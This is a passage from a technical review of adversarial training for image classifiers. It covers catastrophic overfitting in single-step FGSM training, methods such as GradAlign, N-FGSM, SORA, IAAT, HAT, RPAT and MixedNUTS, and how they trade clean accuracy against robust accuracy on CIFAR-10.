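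Gradual increases in the budget failed on CIFAR-10, yet a sudden jump from 8/255 to 32/255 reduced the training loss, so the size of the increase cannot be the main problem. The successful approaches all trained at a moderate budget before moving to a large one. Addepalli and colleagues held the budget at 4/255 for the first quarter of training because this made the network robust sooner, and raised it only afterwards to keep training stable. The unsuccessful schedules started from zero, so their networks may not have been robust enough when the budget became large. But the training losses and network sizes also differed, and some of the failures were due to overfitting, which a longer period at a moderate budget might not fix.

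### Failed optimisation or too little to learn

Training loss may stay flat because training cannot find better weights that exist, or because the budget is so large that no weights do much better than a constant classifier. If a different training procedure reaches a lower loss at the same budget, the first explanation is correct.

By that test, the stalls just above 16/255 are probably optimisation failures. Five epochs of training from a robust starting point were enough to reach 32% robust accuracy at 16/255, and nothing about the images makes robust classification impossible at that budget.

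The cause of the stall at 32/255 is less clear. The loss fell there too once training started from a robust network, so the stall was at least partly a failure of optimisation. Yet the resulting 33% clean and 16% robust accuracy are almost the same as the 34.70% and 16.10% that Lin measured under PGD with a different network and training procedure. Such similar results would be unlikely if the starting point were the main obstacle. Many images perturbed at this budget no longer show their original class, which would limit any method that trains on the original labels.

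Comparing a network's error with the lowest possible error cannot fully separate limits on the functions the network can represent from problems with optimisation, because the lowest possible error assumes a classifier of any form. Dai and colleagues found a large gap on three CIFAR-10 classes and attributed it to either of these causes. Larger networks helped only slightly at small budgets and not at all at large ones, which makes a simple lack of size a less likely explanation, though their experiments used ℓ2 attacks.

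Training loss can also fall without the network becoming robust. When Shaeiri and colleagues continued training an MNIST network at a budget of 0.5, it kept 80% accuracy under the training attack. No network can be that robust at this budget, because the attacker can turn every image into the same grey. The network had instead learned to obstruct the training attack. PGD with smaller steps and 1,000 iterations reduced its accuracy to 30%, and an attack that used the gradient's actual values instead of their signs reduced it to between 14% and 20%. Replacing PGD with FGSM during training at a budget of 0.4 caused a similar problem. Training from random weights no longer stalled, but the network had obfuscated gradients.

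## Sudden failure of single-step training as the budget rises

On CIFAR-10, training with a single-step attack can also produce a network that resists only that attack, even at budgets as small as 8/255. Researchers still use single-step attacks because they need less computation than multi-step attacks. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) counts two forward and two backward passes per batch of images for FGSM training, eleven of each for PGD-10 and one of each for ordinary training. The saving in time can be smaller than these counts suggest. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) reports 0.7 to 0.8 hours for a 100-epoch run with the best two-pass methods and about two hours with multi-step training.

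This failure is called catastrophic overfitting. Accuracy under PGD falls to almost zero, often within one epoch, while accuracy under FGSM stays high or rises. Robust overfitting, by contrast, develops over many epochs and only partly reduces robust accuracy. Teymourian and colleagues credit the discovery of catastrophic overfitting to Wong, Rice and Kolter's *Fast is better than free* (2020), although Mądry and colleagues had already described related problems with one-step attacks.

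### What the collapse looks like

Pan trained a ResNet-18 with FGSM at 8/255 and saw the collapse between epochs 19 and 21 with each of three random seeds. In one run, PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single epoch. Between the last healthy checkpoint and the next one, 100 batches later, PGD-10 accuracy fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the directions of the training attack and a PGD attack fell from 0.82 to 0.00, which means the two directions had become unrelated.

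Weak multi-step attacks can miss the collapse too. PGD with three steps of 2/255 measured 86% accuracy on a network that PGD-10 defeated.

Teymourian and colleagues attacked a PreActResNet-18 that had collapsed during FGSM training at 8/255. The table gives the network's percentage accuracy at several test budgets.

| Test budget | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 3/255 | 38.17 | 0.19 |
| 5/255 | 91.33 | 0.04 |
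| 9/255 | 58.07 | 0.04 |
| 13/255 | 49.33 | 0.07 |
| 17/255 | 41.18 | 0.04 |

True robust accuracy cannot rise with the test budget, so the 91.33% does not measure robustness. It even exceeds the average clean accuracy of such networks, 83.80%. Teymourian and colleagues call this pattern epsilon overfitting, meaning that the network is robust to steps of some lengths along the FGSM direction but not others.

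### How curvature defeats a single step

FGSM relies on the loss being roughly linear, so curvature can make it miss. Let g be the gradient of the loss at image x and p the sign of each of its entries. After a step of length a in the direction p, the loss is approximately

L(x + ap) ≈ L(x) + a‖g‖₁ + ½a²pᵀHp,

where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the loss curves. FGSM takes account only of the term a‖g‖₁, which grows in proportion to the step. The curvature term grows with the square of the step, so it matters more as epsilon rises.

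If pᵀHp is negative, the loss rises to a peak and then falls. It returns to its original value at twice the peak's distance, and beyond that the altered image is easier to classify than the original. The next table shows this for a peak at 6/255.

| FGSM step | Change in loss, as a share of the rise at the peak |
|---|---|
| 4/255 | 89% |
| 6/255 | 100% |
| 8/255 | 89% |
| 12/255 | 0% |
| 16/255 | −178% |

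The same curvature barely weakens FGSM at 8/255 but makes it useless at 12/255. The curvature needed to cancel the attack's effect entirely is half as large at 16/255 as at 8/255. These figures only illustrate the mechanism, because the quadratic formula becomes less accurate over long steps.

FGSM training lowers the loss at the end of the step, even if the loss peaks somewhere before it. A network can therefore reduce its training loss by bending the loss surface, without becoming robust to the smaller perturbations along the step. The perturbed images are then barely harder to classify than the originals, so training becomes similar to ordinary training, which is consistent with the rise in clean accuracy.

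Lin calls an altered image abnormal if the attack step has lowered its loss. Training on abnormal examples bends the decision boundary further, which produces more of them. This feedback could explain why the collapse is so sudden. In Lin's experiments with epsilon at 16/255, FGSM with a random starting point collapsed in the ninth epoch. A penalty that suppresses abnormal examples prevented the collapse, which is evidence that they help cause it.

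### Gradient alignment

If the loss were linear across the cube, its gradient would be the same at every point. Andriushchenko and Flammarion, in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), turned this into a measure called gradient alignment:

cos( ∇ₓL(x), ∇ₓL(x + η) ),

where η is random noise of up to ε in each pixel value. A value of 1 means that the two gradients point the same way. Their method, GradAlign, adds λ(1 − alignment) to the training loss, so the network pays a penalty for bending its loss surface. Teymourian and colleagues used the recommended λ of 0.2 and found no collapse at 8/255 on any of four convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. The method needs an extra forward pass and about three times as much memory as FGSM training.

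Teymourian and colleagues proposed a cheaper measure, PertAlign, which compares the gradient at the start of the attack with the gradient at the altered image. Training already computes nearly everything this requires. For a short step a, they derived

1 − PertAlign ≈ ½a²‖h⊥‖²,

where h is Hp/‖g‖ and h⊥ is the part of h at right angles to the gradient. For a given curvature, doubling the step therefore quadruples the misalignment.

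In one FGSM run, both measures began to drop around batch 3,775, about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly separated. Pan found a longer warning period with a similar measure, the cosine between the training attack and a PGD attack, which fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before robustness collapsed. Checking once per epoch would usually miss either warning.

Teymourian and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results at 8/255 do not support their argument that GradAlign restricts a network too much and lowers its clean accuracy. A PreActResNet-18 trained with GradAlign had 82.40% clean accuracy, compared with 79.90% for their own method. Its AutoAttack accuracy was lower, at 42.49% compared with 43.83%.

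### Random starts and N-FGSM

To prevent this failure, Wong and colleagues added random noise of up to ε to each pixel value, took a step of 10/255 and clipped the total change to the 8/255 budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion attributed the method's success to smaller perturbations. If the noise is independent of the gradient's sign, pixel values change by about 0.86ε on average, compared with ε for plain FGSM.

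That explanation does not work for noise-augmented FGSM (N-FGSM), which de Jorge and colleagues introduced in *Make Some Noise* (2022). N-FGSM adds noise of up to 2ε, takes a step of ε and does not clip the result to the budget. Under the same assumption, the average change is 1.25ε, and a single value can move by as much as 3ε. When the step size and test budget are both 8/255, some pixel values can therefore change by 24/255 during training.

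Teymourian and colleagues attribute the success of N-FGSM to the variety of distances at which altered images land, which keeps a network from lowering its loss only at the end of one fixed step. The idea is plausible, but one of their experiments gives it little support. On PathMNIST, a set of medical tissue images where catastrophic overfitting is more common, removing the random step lengths from their method lowered PGD-10 accuracy only from 45.56% to 45.35%. The attack still had a random start, so some variety remained.

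### How SORA sets its step

SORA, the method of Teymourian and colleagues, estimates how far the loss keeps rising along the attack direction p. The slope in that direction is ‖g‖₁ at the start of the step and pᵀg′ at its end, where g and g′ are the gradients at the image before and after the step. If a is the step size and r is the ratio of the second slope to the first, a quadratic loss peaks at a distance of a/(1 − r) from the start. For example, if the slope halves over a step of 4/255, the loss should peak at 8/255.

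To keep the estimate stable, SORA uses a fixed numerator of 0.02, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and a running average v of the ratio. The longest step for the next batch is

a* = min( 2ε, 0.02/(1 − v) ),

or simply 2ε if v is at least 1. Training then proceeds as follows.

1. The program adds random noise of up to ε to each pixel value and computes the gradient.
2. For each pixel value, it draws a random step length between 0 and a* and moves the value in the direction of the gradient's sign. It keeps values within the valid pixel range but does not clip them to the budget.
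3. It updates the network's weights on the altered images. The same backward pass also supplies g′.
4. It updates v, giving the new ratio a weight of 5%, and calculates a* for the next batch.

SORA takes its estimate from the previous batch, on the assumption that neither the network nor the type of image changes much from one batch to the next. It therefore needs only two forward and two backward passes, the same as FGSM.

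The formula shortens the step only when v falls below about 0.68 at a training budget of 8/255, or 0.84 at 16/255. During CIFAR-10 training at 8/255, the step stayed at its upper limit after a few early batches, so adapting it had little effect. The choice of limit mattered much more. The following results are for three limits with the other settings unchanged.

| Longest allowed step | Clean (%) | PGD-10 (%) |
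|---|---|---|
| 1.5ε | 83.97 | 45.70 |
| 2ε | 79.84 | 48.70 |
| 2.5ε | 75.87 | 49.36 |

Raising the limit has much the same effect as raising the training budget. Each increase adds less robustness than the one before and lowers clean accuracy by about four points.

### Results from 4/255 to 16/255

Teymourian and colleagues compared four single-step methods at four budgets. MultiGrad computes gradients from three random starting points and changes only the pixel values for which all three gradients have the same sign. ATAS gives each image its own step length, with shorter steps for images whose gradients have been large. Each pair of percentages in the table is clean accuracy followed by PGD-10 accuracy. Judging by the scores, the training and test budgets were equal.

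| Method | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAS | 90.63 / 61.53 | 87.25 / 41.91 | 86.89 / 12.08 | 83.89 / 8.86 |
| MultiGrad | 87.56 / 66.49 | 80.62 / 48.22 | 73.50 / 36.65 | 74.87 / 0.00 |
| N-FGSM | 87.40 / 66.44 | 79.05 / 48.73 | 69.36 / 37.54 | 61.20 / 29.23 |
| SORA | 87.85 / 66.86 | 79.90 / 48.64 | 72.18 / 37.32 | 67.66 / 27.12 |

The 48.22% given here for MultiGrad at 8/255 comes from the paper's main PGD-10 results. The original table lists 43.33%, which is MultiGrad's AutoAttack score.

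N-FGSM declines gradually, losing 26 points of clean accuracy and 37 points of robust accuracy between 4/255 and 16/255. MultiGrad is about as robust as N-FGSM up to 12/255 but has no robustness at 16/255, where its clean accuracy rises slightly. ATAS has the highest clean accuracy throughout but loses most of its robustness between 8/255 and 12/255. Its PGD-10 accuracy at 12/255 has a standard deviation of 9.60 points, so the outcome depended heavily on the random seed.

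At 4/255, SORA has slightly higher clean and robust accuracy than N-FGSM. At 8/255 and 12/255, their robust accuracies are too close to separate, but SORA's clean accuracy is 0.85 and 2.82 points higher, respectively. At 16/255, SORA has 6.46 points more clean accuracy but 2.11 points less robust accuracy. Its clearest advantage in robustness is on other datasets, such as PathMNIST, where it had 35.54% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 1.90% for N-FGSM, with each method's settings held fixed across datasets.

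Neither N-FGSM nor SORA matches multi-step training. At 8/255, they score 43.95% and 43.83% under AutoAttack, compared with 46.15% for PGD-10 training on the same PreActResNet-18. At 16/255, Lin's multi-step network had about the same clean accuracy as SORA's and was about two points more robust, even under a stronger attack than PGD-10. At 32/255, Lin's multi-step training barely beat a constant classifier under AutoAttack, so a single-step method would have little robustness to preserve even if it avoided collapse.

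### Features, shortcuts and drifting weights

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) offers an explanation of the collapse based on what the network has learned, rather than on the curvature of the loss around an image. In its experiments, a measure of how much the classes shared features dropped sharply after catastrophic overfitting. The paper concludes that the network had almost completely forgotten the features that help it recognise more than one class. The features therefore disappeared along with robustness, but their loss could be a result of the collapse as well as a cause.

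*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, in which a network learns to respond to a planted pattern called a trigger. Here the trigger would be the FGSM perturbation. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the gradient, so the perturbation can carry information about that label. A network that learned to use this information could classify FGSM images more accurately than clean ones, as some collapsed networks do.

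Lin similarly attributes the collapse to "pseudo-robust shortcuts" in the network's layers, which let the network resist the training attack without being truly robust. These shortcuts can be disrupted by perturbing the weights during training, by amounts that vary between layers. All these accounts are compatible with a bent loss surface, since a network needs some feature or shortcut to bend it.

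To find out why training does not undo the damage, Pan compared the collapsed weights with a running average of the weights from earlier steps, which kept 44% to 46% accuracy under PGD-10 throughout the collapse. Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by no more than 7.5%, but removed 69% to 77% of the PGD-10 accuracy. The training loss therefore gives almost no signal to push the weights back.

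Pan's remedy is to reset the network to its averaged weights when PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images falls more than eight points below its best value. He combined this with a new training loss that, without resets, collapsed in two of four runs at 8/255. With resets, none of the four runs collapsed, and AutoAttack accuracy averaged 50.45%, about the same as the 50.49% from multi-step training with averaged weights. The result is sensitive to when the reset happens. With one seed, a threshold of eight points gave a final score of 50.61%, but a threshold of ten triggered the reset an epoch later and gave 7.94%.

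Four successful runs are also weak evidence of reliability, since Pan calculates that the true failure rate could be as high as 53%. The remedy does not work for plain FGSM training, where the averaged weights eventually lose robustness too.

### The threshold depends on the network and the schedule

The next table gives the budgets at which methods collapsed or trained without collapsing on CIFAR-10. Pan reported the 100-epoch result, Lin reported the collapse of random-start FGSM at 16/255, and the other results come from Teymourian and colleagues. A dash means no tested budget fits the column.

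| Method | Network | Epochs | Highest budget without collapse | Lowest budget with collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | ResNet-18 | 100 | – | 8/255 |
| FGSM | PreActResNet-18 | 30 | – | 8/255 |
| Random-start FGSM | PreActResNet-18 | 30 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
| Random-start FGSM | WRN-28-10 | 30 | – | 8/255 |
| GradAlign | PreActResNet-18 | 30 | 8/255 | – |
| ATAS | PreActResNet-18 | 30 | 8/255 | 12/255 |
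| MultiGrad | PreActResNet-18 | 30 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
| N-FGSM | PreActResNet-18 | 30 | 16/255 | – |
| SORA | PreActResNet-18 | 30 | 16/255 | – |

These budgets are approximate thresholds, because most methods have results at only a few values and collapse can depend on chance. On a ResNet-18, random-start FGSM at 8/255 averaged 14.15% under AutoAttack with a standard deviation of 20.01 points. Three runs would give these figures if one scored about 42% and the other two scored zero. On the larger WRN-28-10, the average was 0.00%, so every run collapsed.

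The training recipe also changes the result. In Teymourian and colleagues' experiments, NuAT, which penalises differences between a network's outputs on clean and altered images, averaged 18.60% under AutoAttack on a ResNet-18 at 8/255. It averaged 50.10% with the same type of network and budget in Pan and Yao's *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), which compares more than twenty fast methods under uniform training settings. The benchmark uses 100 epochs, softened labels and averaged weights, and selects the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images. Even plain FGSM training scores 37.28% there, because the selected checkpoint can come from before the collapse.

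## Methods that shift the balance between clean and robust accuracy

Lowering the training budget raises clean accuracy but reduces robustness somewhat, so a new method is useful only if it does better than a smaller budget would. A method succeeds most clearly when it raises both accuracies on the same network. If it raises one and lowers the other, it may only have moved the network along the existing trade-off curve, as changing the budget does. The CIFAR-10 results below use a test budget of 8/255 unless otherwise stated.

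### The weight β in TRADES

In TRADES training, both epsilon and β affect robustness. Epsilon limits how far the attack may move an image, while β sets how much clean loss can be traded for steadier predictions. A change in the weights that raises the clean loss by 0.06 lowers the total loss only if it cuts the penalty for changed predictions by more than 0.03 at β = 2, or by more than 0.01 at β = 6. Raising β does not enlarge the perturbations used in training, so a network trained at 8/255 with a high β has still not been trained on images altered by 12/255.

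Raising β barely improved the robustness of the ViT-B/2 that Wu and colleagues trained on generated images.

| β | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (%) | 95.21 | 94.35 | 94.07 | 93.39 | 93.07 |
| AutoAttack (%) | 71.22 | 71.31 | 71.06 | 70.98 | 70.69 |

Clean and robust accuracy both fall as β rises above 3, and both are higher at β = 2 than at 4, 5 or 6. Of the values tested, only 2 and 3 are sensible choices, and moving from 3 to 2 adds 0.86 points of clean accuracy while barely reducing robustness. The AutoAttack scores span just 0.62 points, so their order could be due to chance. Wu and colleagues tried no value below 2, but robustness must drop somewhere in that range because β = 0 is ordinary training.

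Smaller networks trained with less data show a more familiar trade-off. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, Robey (2024) trained a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and found that raising a trade-off parameter lowered clean accuracy and increased robust accuracy in both. The parameter belongs to a different training method, so its values do not correspond to values of β.

The amount of data probably does not fully explain the ViT-B/2's flat results. Wang and colleagues also used millions of generated images, but according to Wu and colleagues, they found that a WideResNet's robust accuracy was highest at β = 5. The best β therefore seems to depend on the architecture too.

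### A separate budget for each image

Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019) argue in *Instance adaptive adversarial training* that a single budget of 8/255 is too large for some images and needlessly small for others. They show a training image of a bird that looks like a deer after a change of this size. Their method, instance-adaptive adversarial training (IAAT), gives each training image its own budget and updates it once per epoch.

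1. During a warm-up of 5 epochs for a ResNet-18, or 10 for a WideResNet-32-10, every image has a budget of 8/255.
2. After the warm-up, the program attacks each image at its stored budget plus 1.9/255. If the network still gives the correct label, this larger value becomes the candidate budget.
3. If the network fails, the program attacks again at the stored budget. The candidate is the stored budget if the network now succeeds, and 1.9/255 less if it fails again.
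4. The new budget is 90% of the stored value plus 10% of the candidate.
5. The network trains on the image attacked at the new budget. If it misclassifies the unaltered image, it trains on that instead.

A budget can therefore move by at most 0.19/255 per epoch. If an image always fails, its budget takes 43 epochs to fall from 8/255 to zero. In the 100 epochs left after the WideResNet's warm-up, no budget can rise above 27/255. The rule also takes more computation, since each image needs one or two extra attacks per epoch.

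In Balaji and colleagues' experiments, the average budget settled at about 11/255, yet clean accuracy was higher than with a fixed budget of 8/255. Images with small budgets often looked ambiguous, while those with large budgets clearly showed one class. Clean accuracy can stay high despite a high average budget if the large budgets go to images that can tolerate them.

The following table gives percentages. In the transfer test, the altered images come from an attack on a second network trained in the same way. Mixup training, which Balaji and colleagues also tested, blends pairs of images and their labels.

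| Network | Method | Clean | PGD-10 | PGD-1000 | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Fixed 8/255 | 83.20 | 43.79 | 42.36 | 59.80 |
| ResNet-18 | IAAT | 87.26 | 43.08 | 41.16 | 59.87 |
| ResNet-18 | IAAT, no warm-up | 89.62 | 40.55 | 38.08 | 58.89 |
| ResNet-18 | Mixup | 89.47 | 42.60 | 38.49 | 59.48 |
| WideResNet-32-10 | Fixed 8/255 | 86.85 | 46.86 | 44.84 | 62.77 |
| WideResNet-32-10 | IAAT | 91.34 | 48.53 | 46.54 | 58.20 |
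| WideResNet-32-10 | IAAT, no warm-up | 92.62 | 45.12 | 41.11 | 53.08 |
| WideResNet-32-10 | Mixup | 92.57 | 45.01 | 36.44 | 63.57 |

On the ResNet-18, IAAT gained 4.06 points of clean accuracy and lost 1.20 points under PGD-1000. Balaji and colleagues also trained networks at every fixed budget from 1/255 to 8/255, and IAAT did better than the curve through their results, so the change was not just a move along that curve. On the WideResNet, both accuracies rose, but the size of the clean gain is uncertain because two other tables in the paper give a clean accuracy of 90.67% instead of 91.34%.

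The evidence for robustness is weaker. Balaji and colleagues did not use AutoAttack, which appeared in 2020. The WideResNet gained 1.70 points under PGD-1000 but lost 4.57 in the transfer test. Short attacks can also overstate robustness. On the WideResNet, Mixup's score fell by 8.57 points between PGD-10 and PGD-1000, compared with 1.99 for IAAT. The baseline may have suffered from robust overfitting, since training ran for 110 or 200 epochs and the paper describes no early stopping. Part of IAAT's advantage could then come from overfitting less.

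The gain is also not general. On ImageNet, where the fixed training budget was 16/255, IAAT raised a ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 50.99% to 62.71% but lowered its accuracy at a test budget of 16/255 from 35.82% to 22.72%.

#### Margin-based training and Friendly Adversarial Training

Max-margin adversarial training (MMA) also varies the budget between images. It aims to maximise the margin, the distance from each image to the decision boundary, and uses smaller perturbations for images that are hard to defend. GAIRAT and MAIL keep the budget fixed and give more weight to images near the boundary. Wang and Liu collected scores for all three methods, shown here as clean accuracy followed by AutoAttack accuracy in percent.

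| Method | PreActResNet-18 | WideResNet-34-10 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training with averaged weights | 83.50 / 49.89 | 87.66 / 52.65 |
| MMA | 85.50 / 37.20 | 87.80 / 43.10 |
| GAIRAT | 78.70 / 37.70 | 83.00 / 41.80 |
| MAIL | 79.50 / 39.60 | 82.20 / 43.30 |

On the WideResNet, MMA has almost the same clean accuracy as the baseline, PGD training with averaged weights, but its robust accuracy is 9.55 points lower. On the smaller network, its clean accuracy is two points higher than the baseline's and its robust accuracy is 12.69 points lower. GAIRAT and MAIL are worse than the baseline on both measures. The scores come from several papers with different training settings, and averaging the weights helps the baseline, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain gaps this large.

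Friendly Adversarial Training (FAT) also varies the attack from image to image, but without storing a budget for each. It stops each attack soon after the network misclassifies the image, so an image that is easy to attack changes only slightly, while one that is hard to attack receives the full attack. Unlike in IAAT, no image changes by more than the common budget.

In the comparison by Addepalli and colleagues, FAT at 8/255 had 3.24 points more clean accuracy than PGD training and 0.44 points less accuracy under AutoAttack. PGD training with a smaller budget may give a similar trade-off, since FAT also fell behind PGD training at test budgets of 12/255 and 16/255, as a network trained at a smaller budget would. Addepalli and colleagues did not train with PGD below 8/255, so their results do not show whether FAT is better than PGD training at, say, 6/255.

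### Helper examples beyond the budget

In *Helper-Based Adversarial Training*, Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli found that adversarial training increases the margin to the decision boundary more than necessary along some attack directions, and they attributed part of the lost clean accuracy to this excess. Liang, Qian and colleagues (2022) later built another method on the same argument in *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training*.

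Helper-based adversarial training (HAT) tries to stop the boundary from moving too far. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) describes it as a variation of TRADES with an extra term for "helper" examples. If the attack changes an image x to x + δ, the helper example is

x + 2δ.

If the attack raises a pixel value from 120 to 128, that value is 136 in the helper example. *HALO* (2025) defines the helper's label as the class that a standard model predicts for x + δ.

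Suppose the original image is a cat and the standard model classifies the attacked image as a dog. The training label is then "cat" at a change of δ and "dog" at 2δ, which encourages the network to place its boundary between the two. If the standard model still predicts "cat", the label at 2δ is also "cat", and the helper term does not limit how far the boundary moves from the original image. Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training also uses predictions at a larger perturbation, but it blends them into the target for a smaller one.

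*Revisiting the Trade-off between Accuracy and Robustness via Weight Distribution of Filters* (2023) lists HAT at 84.90% clean and 49.08% AutoAttack accuracy for a ResNet-18, and at 86.12% and 51.75% for a WideResNet-34-10, both trained without generated images. Whether these scores are an improvement depends heavily on the baseline. The table shows HAT's score minus the baseline's, in percentage points.

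| Network | Baseline | Source of baseline | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | PGD | Wang and Liu | +1.98 | +2.34 |
| ResNet-18 | TRADES | Wang and Liu | +5.23 | +1.46 |
| ResNet-18 | PGD | Addepalli and colleagues | +3.78 | +0.50 |
| ResNet-18 | TRADES | Addepalli and colleagues | +4.37 | −0.34 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | TRADES | RobustBench | +1.20 | −1.33 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | PGD with averaged weights | Wang and Liu | −1.54 | −0.90 |

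On the ResNet-18, HAT gains between 1.98 and 5.23 points of clean accuracy and loses at most 0.34 points of robust accuracy, so it probably improves the trade-off there. On the WideResNet, HAT has higher clean accuracy but lower robust accuracy than TRADES. PGD training with averaged weights beats HAT on both. All of these scores come from AutoAttack, but from separate training runs with different settings.

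Hameed and Buesser (2022), in *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting*, note that several remedies for robust overfitting lower clean accuracy more than standard adversarial training does. When they added helper examples that take little compute to generate, such methods reached higher clean accuracy without losing robust accuracy.

The 2023 paper that lists HAT's scores shows why a single combined score can mislead. Its own network, AW-Net, has 93.08% clean and 44.56% AutoAttack accuracy, an average of 68.82%. The ResNet-18 trained with HAT has a lower average, 66.99%, but its AutoAttack accuracy is 4.52 points higher.

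### Even changes along the attack path

Wang and Liu blame outputs that are too steady inside the perturbation budget, rather than margins that are too large beyond it. They measured how far perturbing an image moves a ResNet-18's logits. In a standard model tested with random noise, the logits moved further on misclassified images than on correctly classified ones. In a PGD-trained network attacked with PGD-20, they moved less on the misclassified images. Wang and Liu concluded that adversarial training already holds the outputs too steady on the images where the defence fails, which leaves it little information for placing the decision boundary.

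Robust Perception Adversarial Training (RPAT) therefore encourages the logits to change evenly along the path from the original image x to the altered image x′. Let m be the midpoint of that path and z the logits. With the default settings, RPAT adds to the ordinary PGD training loss a penalty on the mean squared difference between

2(z(m) − z(x)) and 2(z(x′) − z(m)).

The penalty is zero when the logits at the midpoint are the average of those at the original and altered images. For example, if the logit for "cat" falls from 6 on the original to 2 on the altered image, a midpoint value of 4 gives no penalty. If the midpoint value is 5 instead, the slope is −2 over the first half and −6 over the second, taking the full distance between the images as 1. The difference of 4 contributes 16 to the squared penalty before averaging.

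The penalty is also zero if the logits do not change. RPAT therefore allows the outputs to change under attack but does not require them to, so it does not directly correct the excessive steadiness that motivated the method. It penalises curvature, as Wang and Liu show in a theorem about second derivatives. Its benefits may come mainly from making the network smoother.

Wang and Liu added the RPAT penalty to several existing methods. MART puts more weight on changed predictions for images that the network classifies poorly. Consistency-AT encourages the network to make similar predictions for copies of an image that have been cropped or recoloured differently and then attacked. CutMix pastes part of one training image into another. The table gives each score without RPAT and then with it, as a percentage averaged over three runs.

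| Network | Starting method | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | PGD | 82.92 → 83.20 | 46.74 → 48.00 |
| ResNet-18 | TRADES | 79.67 → 80.02 | 47.62 → 47.47 |
| ResNet-18 | MART | 77.93 → 75.44 | 46.70 → 47.03 |
| ResNet-18 | Consistency-AT | 83.42 → 84.12 | 47.72 → 48.98 |
| PreActResNet-18 | ReBAT | 82.09 → 82.63 | 50.72 → 51.00 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | ReBAT | 85.25 → 86.76 | 54.78 → 54.97 |
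| WideResNet-34-10 | ReBAT with CutMix | 86.66 → 87.57 | 55.64 → 55.79 |

RPAT raises both clean and robust accuracy in five of the seven comparisons, whereas a move along the trade-off curve would raise one and lower the other. The gains of about 1.3 points in robust accuracy for PGD training and Consistency-AT are the most convincing. With MART, RPAT loses 2.49 points of clean accuracy and gains only 0.33 points under AutoAttack.

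The gains in robust accuracy from adding RPAT to ReBAT are much less certain. For the PreActResNet-18, the ReBAT paper reports 51.13% under AutoAttack without RPAT, slightly more than Wang and Liu measured for ReBAT with RPAT. On the WideResNet, adding RPAT raised ReBAT's clean accuracy by 1.51 points, which is large enough to matter even if robust accuracy did not really change.

These methods recover only a small part of the clean accuracy lost in adversarial training. The ResNet-18 trained with PGD and RPAT is still about 11 points below the 94.21% that Balaji and colleagues measured for a standard ResNet-18. *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) likewise describes earlier methods as losing over 10% of accuracy without being much more robust than PGD training. The paper uses this claim to motivate its own method, which adds a dummy class to relax the requirement that original and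 altered images belong to the same class.

### Mixing a standard and a robust network

A different approach leaves training alone and combines two finished networks. In Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, a standard network supplies clean accuracy and a robust network supplies resistance to attack. The mixture gives each class the probability

(1 − α) · p_standard + α · p_robust,

where α is between 0.5 and 1.

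Mixing works because robust networks tend to be more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack. Suppose the robust network's weight in the mixture, α, is 0.8. On an unaltered image of a cat, the robust network gives "dog" 45% and "cat" 40%, while the standard network gives "cat" 100%. The mixture gives "dog" 36% and "cat" 52%, which corrects the mistake. Now suppose an attack makes the standard network give "dog" 100%, but the robust network still gives "cat" 70% and "dog" 10%. The mixture gives "cat" 56% and "dog" 28%, so the attack fails.

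The exact condition follows from the formula. If the standard network puts all its probability on one wrong class, the mixture is still correct when the robust network's probability for the right class exceeds that for the wrong one by more than

(1 − α)/α.

At α = 0.8 this threshold is 0.25. At α = 0.5 it is 1, so the standard network can overrule almost any answer.

MixedNUTS sharpens both networks' outputs before mixing them. It gives the standard network's predicted class a probability of exactly 1. This does little harm under attack, when a standard network already gives a wrong class a probability close to 1. For the robust network, it rescales the logits to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, shifts them by a constant, pushes small values towards zero and raises the result to a power. This widens the gap in confidence between clear and doubtful predictions, almost always without changing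 the predicted class.

Three numbers control this transformation. The program tries 512 combinations of them. For each one, it sets α so that 98.5% of the attacked images that the robust network classifies correctly stay above the threshold. It then keeps the combination with the fewest confident mistakes on unaltered images. Once a strong attack has run on a small set of images, the search takes less than ten seconds on a laptop. A user can shift the balance later by repeating the search with a different percentage, whereas changing β or the training budget requires training a new network.

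#### Attacking the mixture

Mixing makes robustness harder to measure. The standard network's output is always 0 or 1 for each class, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. An attack that follows the mixture's gradient therefore gets no information about how to fool that network, and its failure would be little evidence that the mixture is robust. The mixture is also an easier target than the robust network alone, because once the standard network is wrong, the attacker only has to bring the robust network's lead below the threshold, without reversing its decision.

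Bai and colleagues therefore strengthened AutoAttack and adapted it to the mixture. The resulting score is much better evidence than one from unmodified AutoAttack, but the same group designed both the defence and the attack. The threshold condition is a partial check because it does not depend on the standard network. However, it guarantees robustness only for images on which the robust network keeps a large enough lead everywhere in the ball, which an attack cannot prove.

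#### What mixing gains

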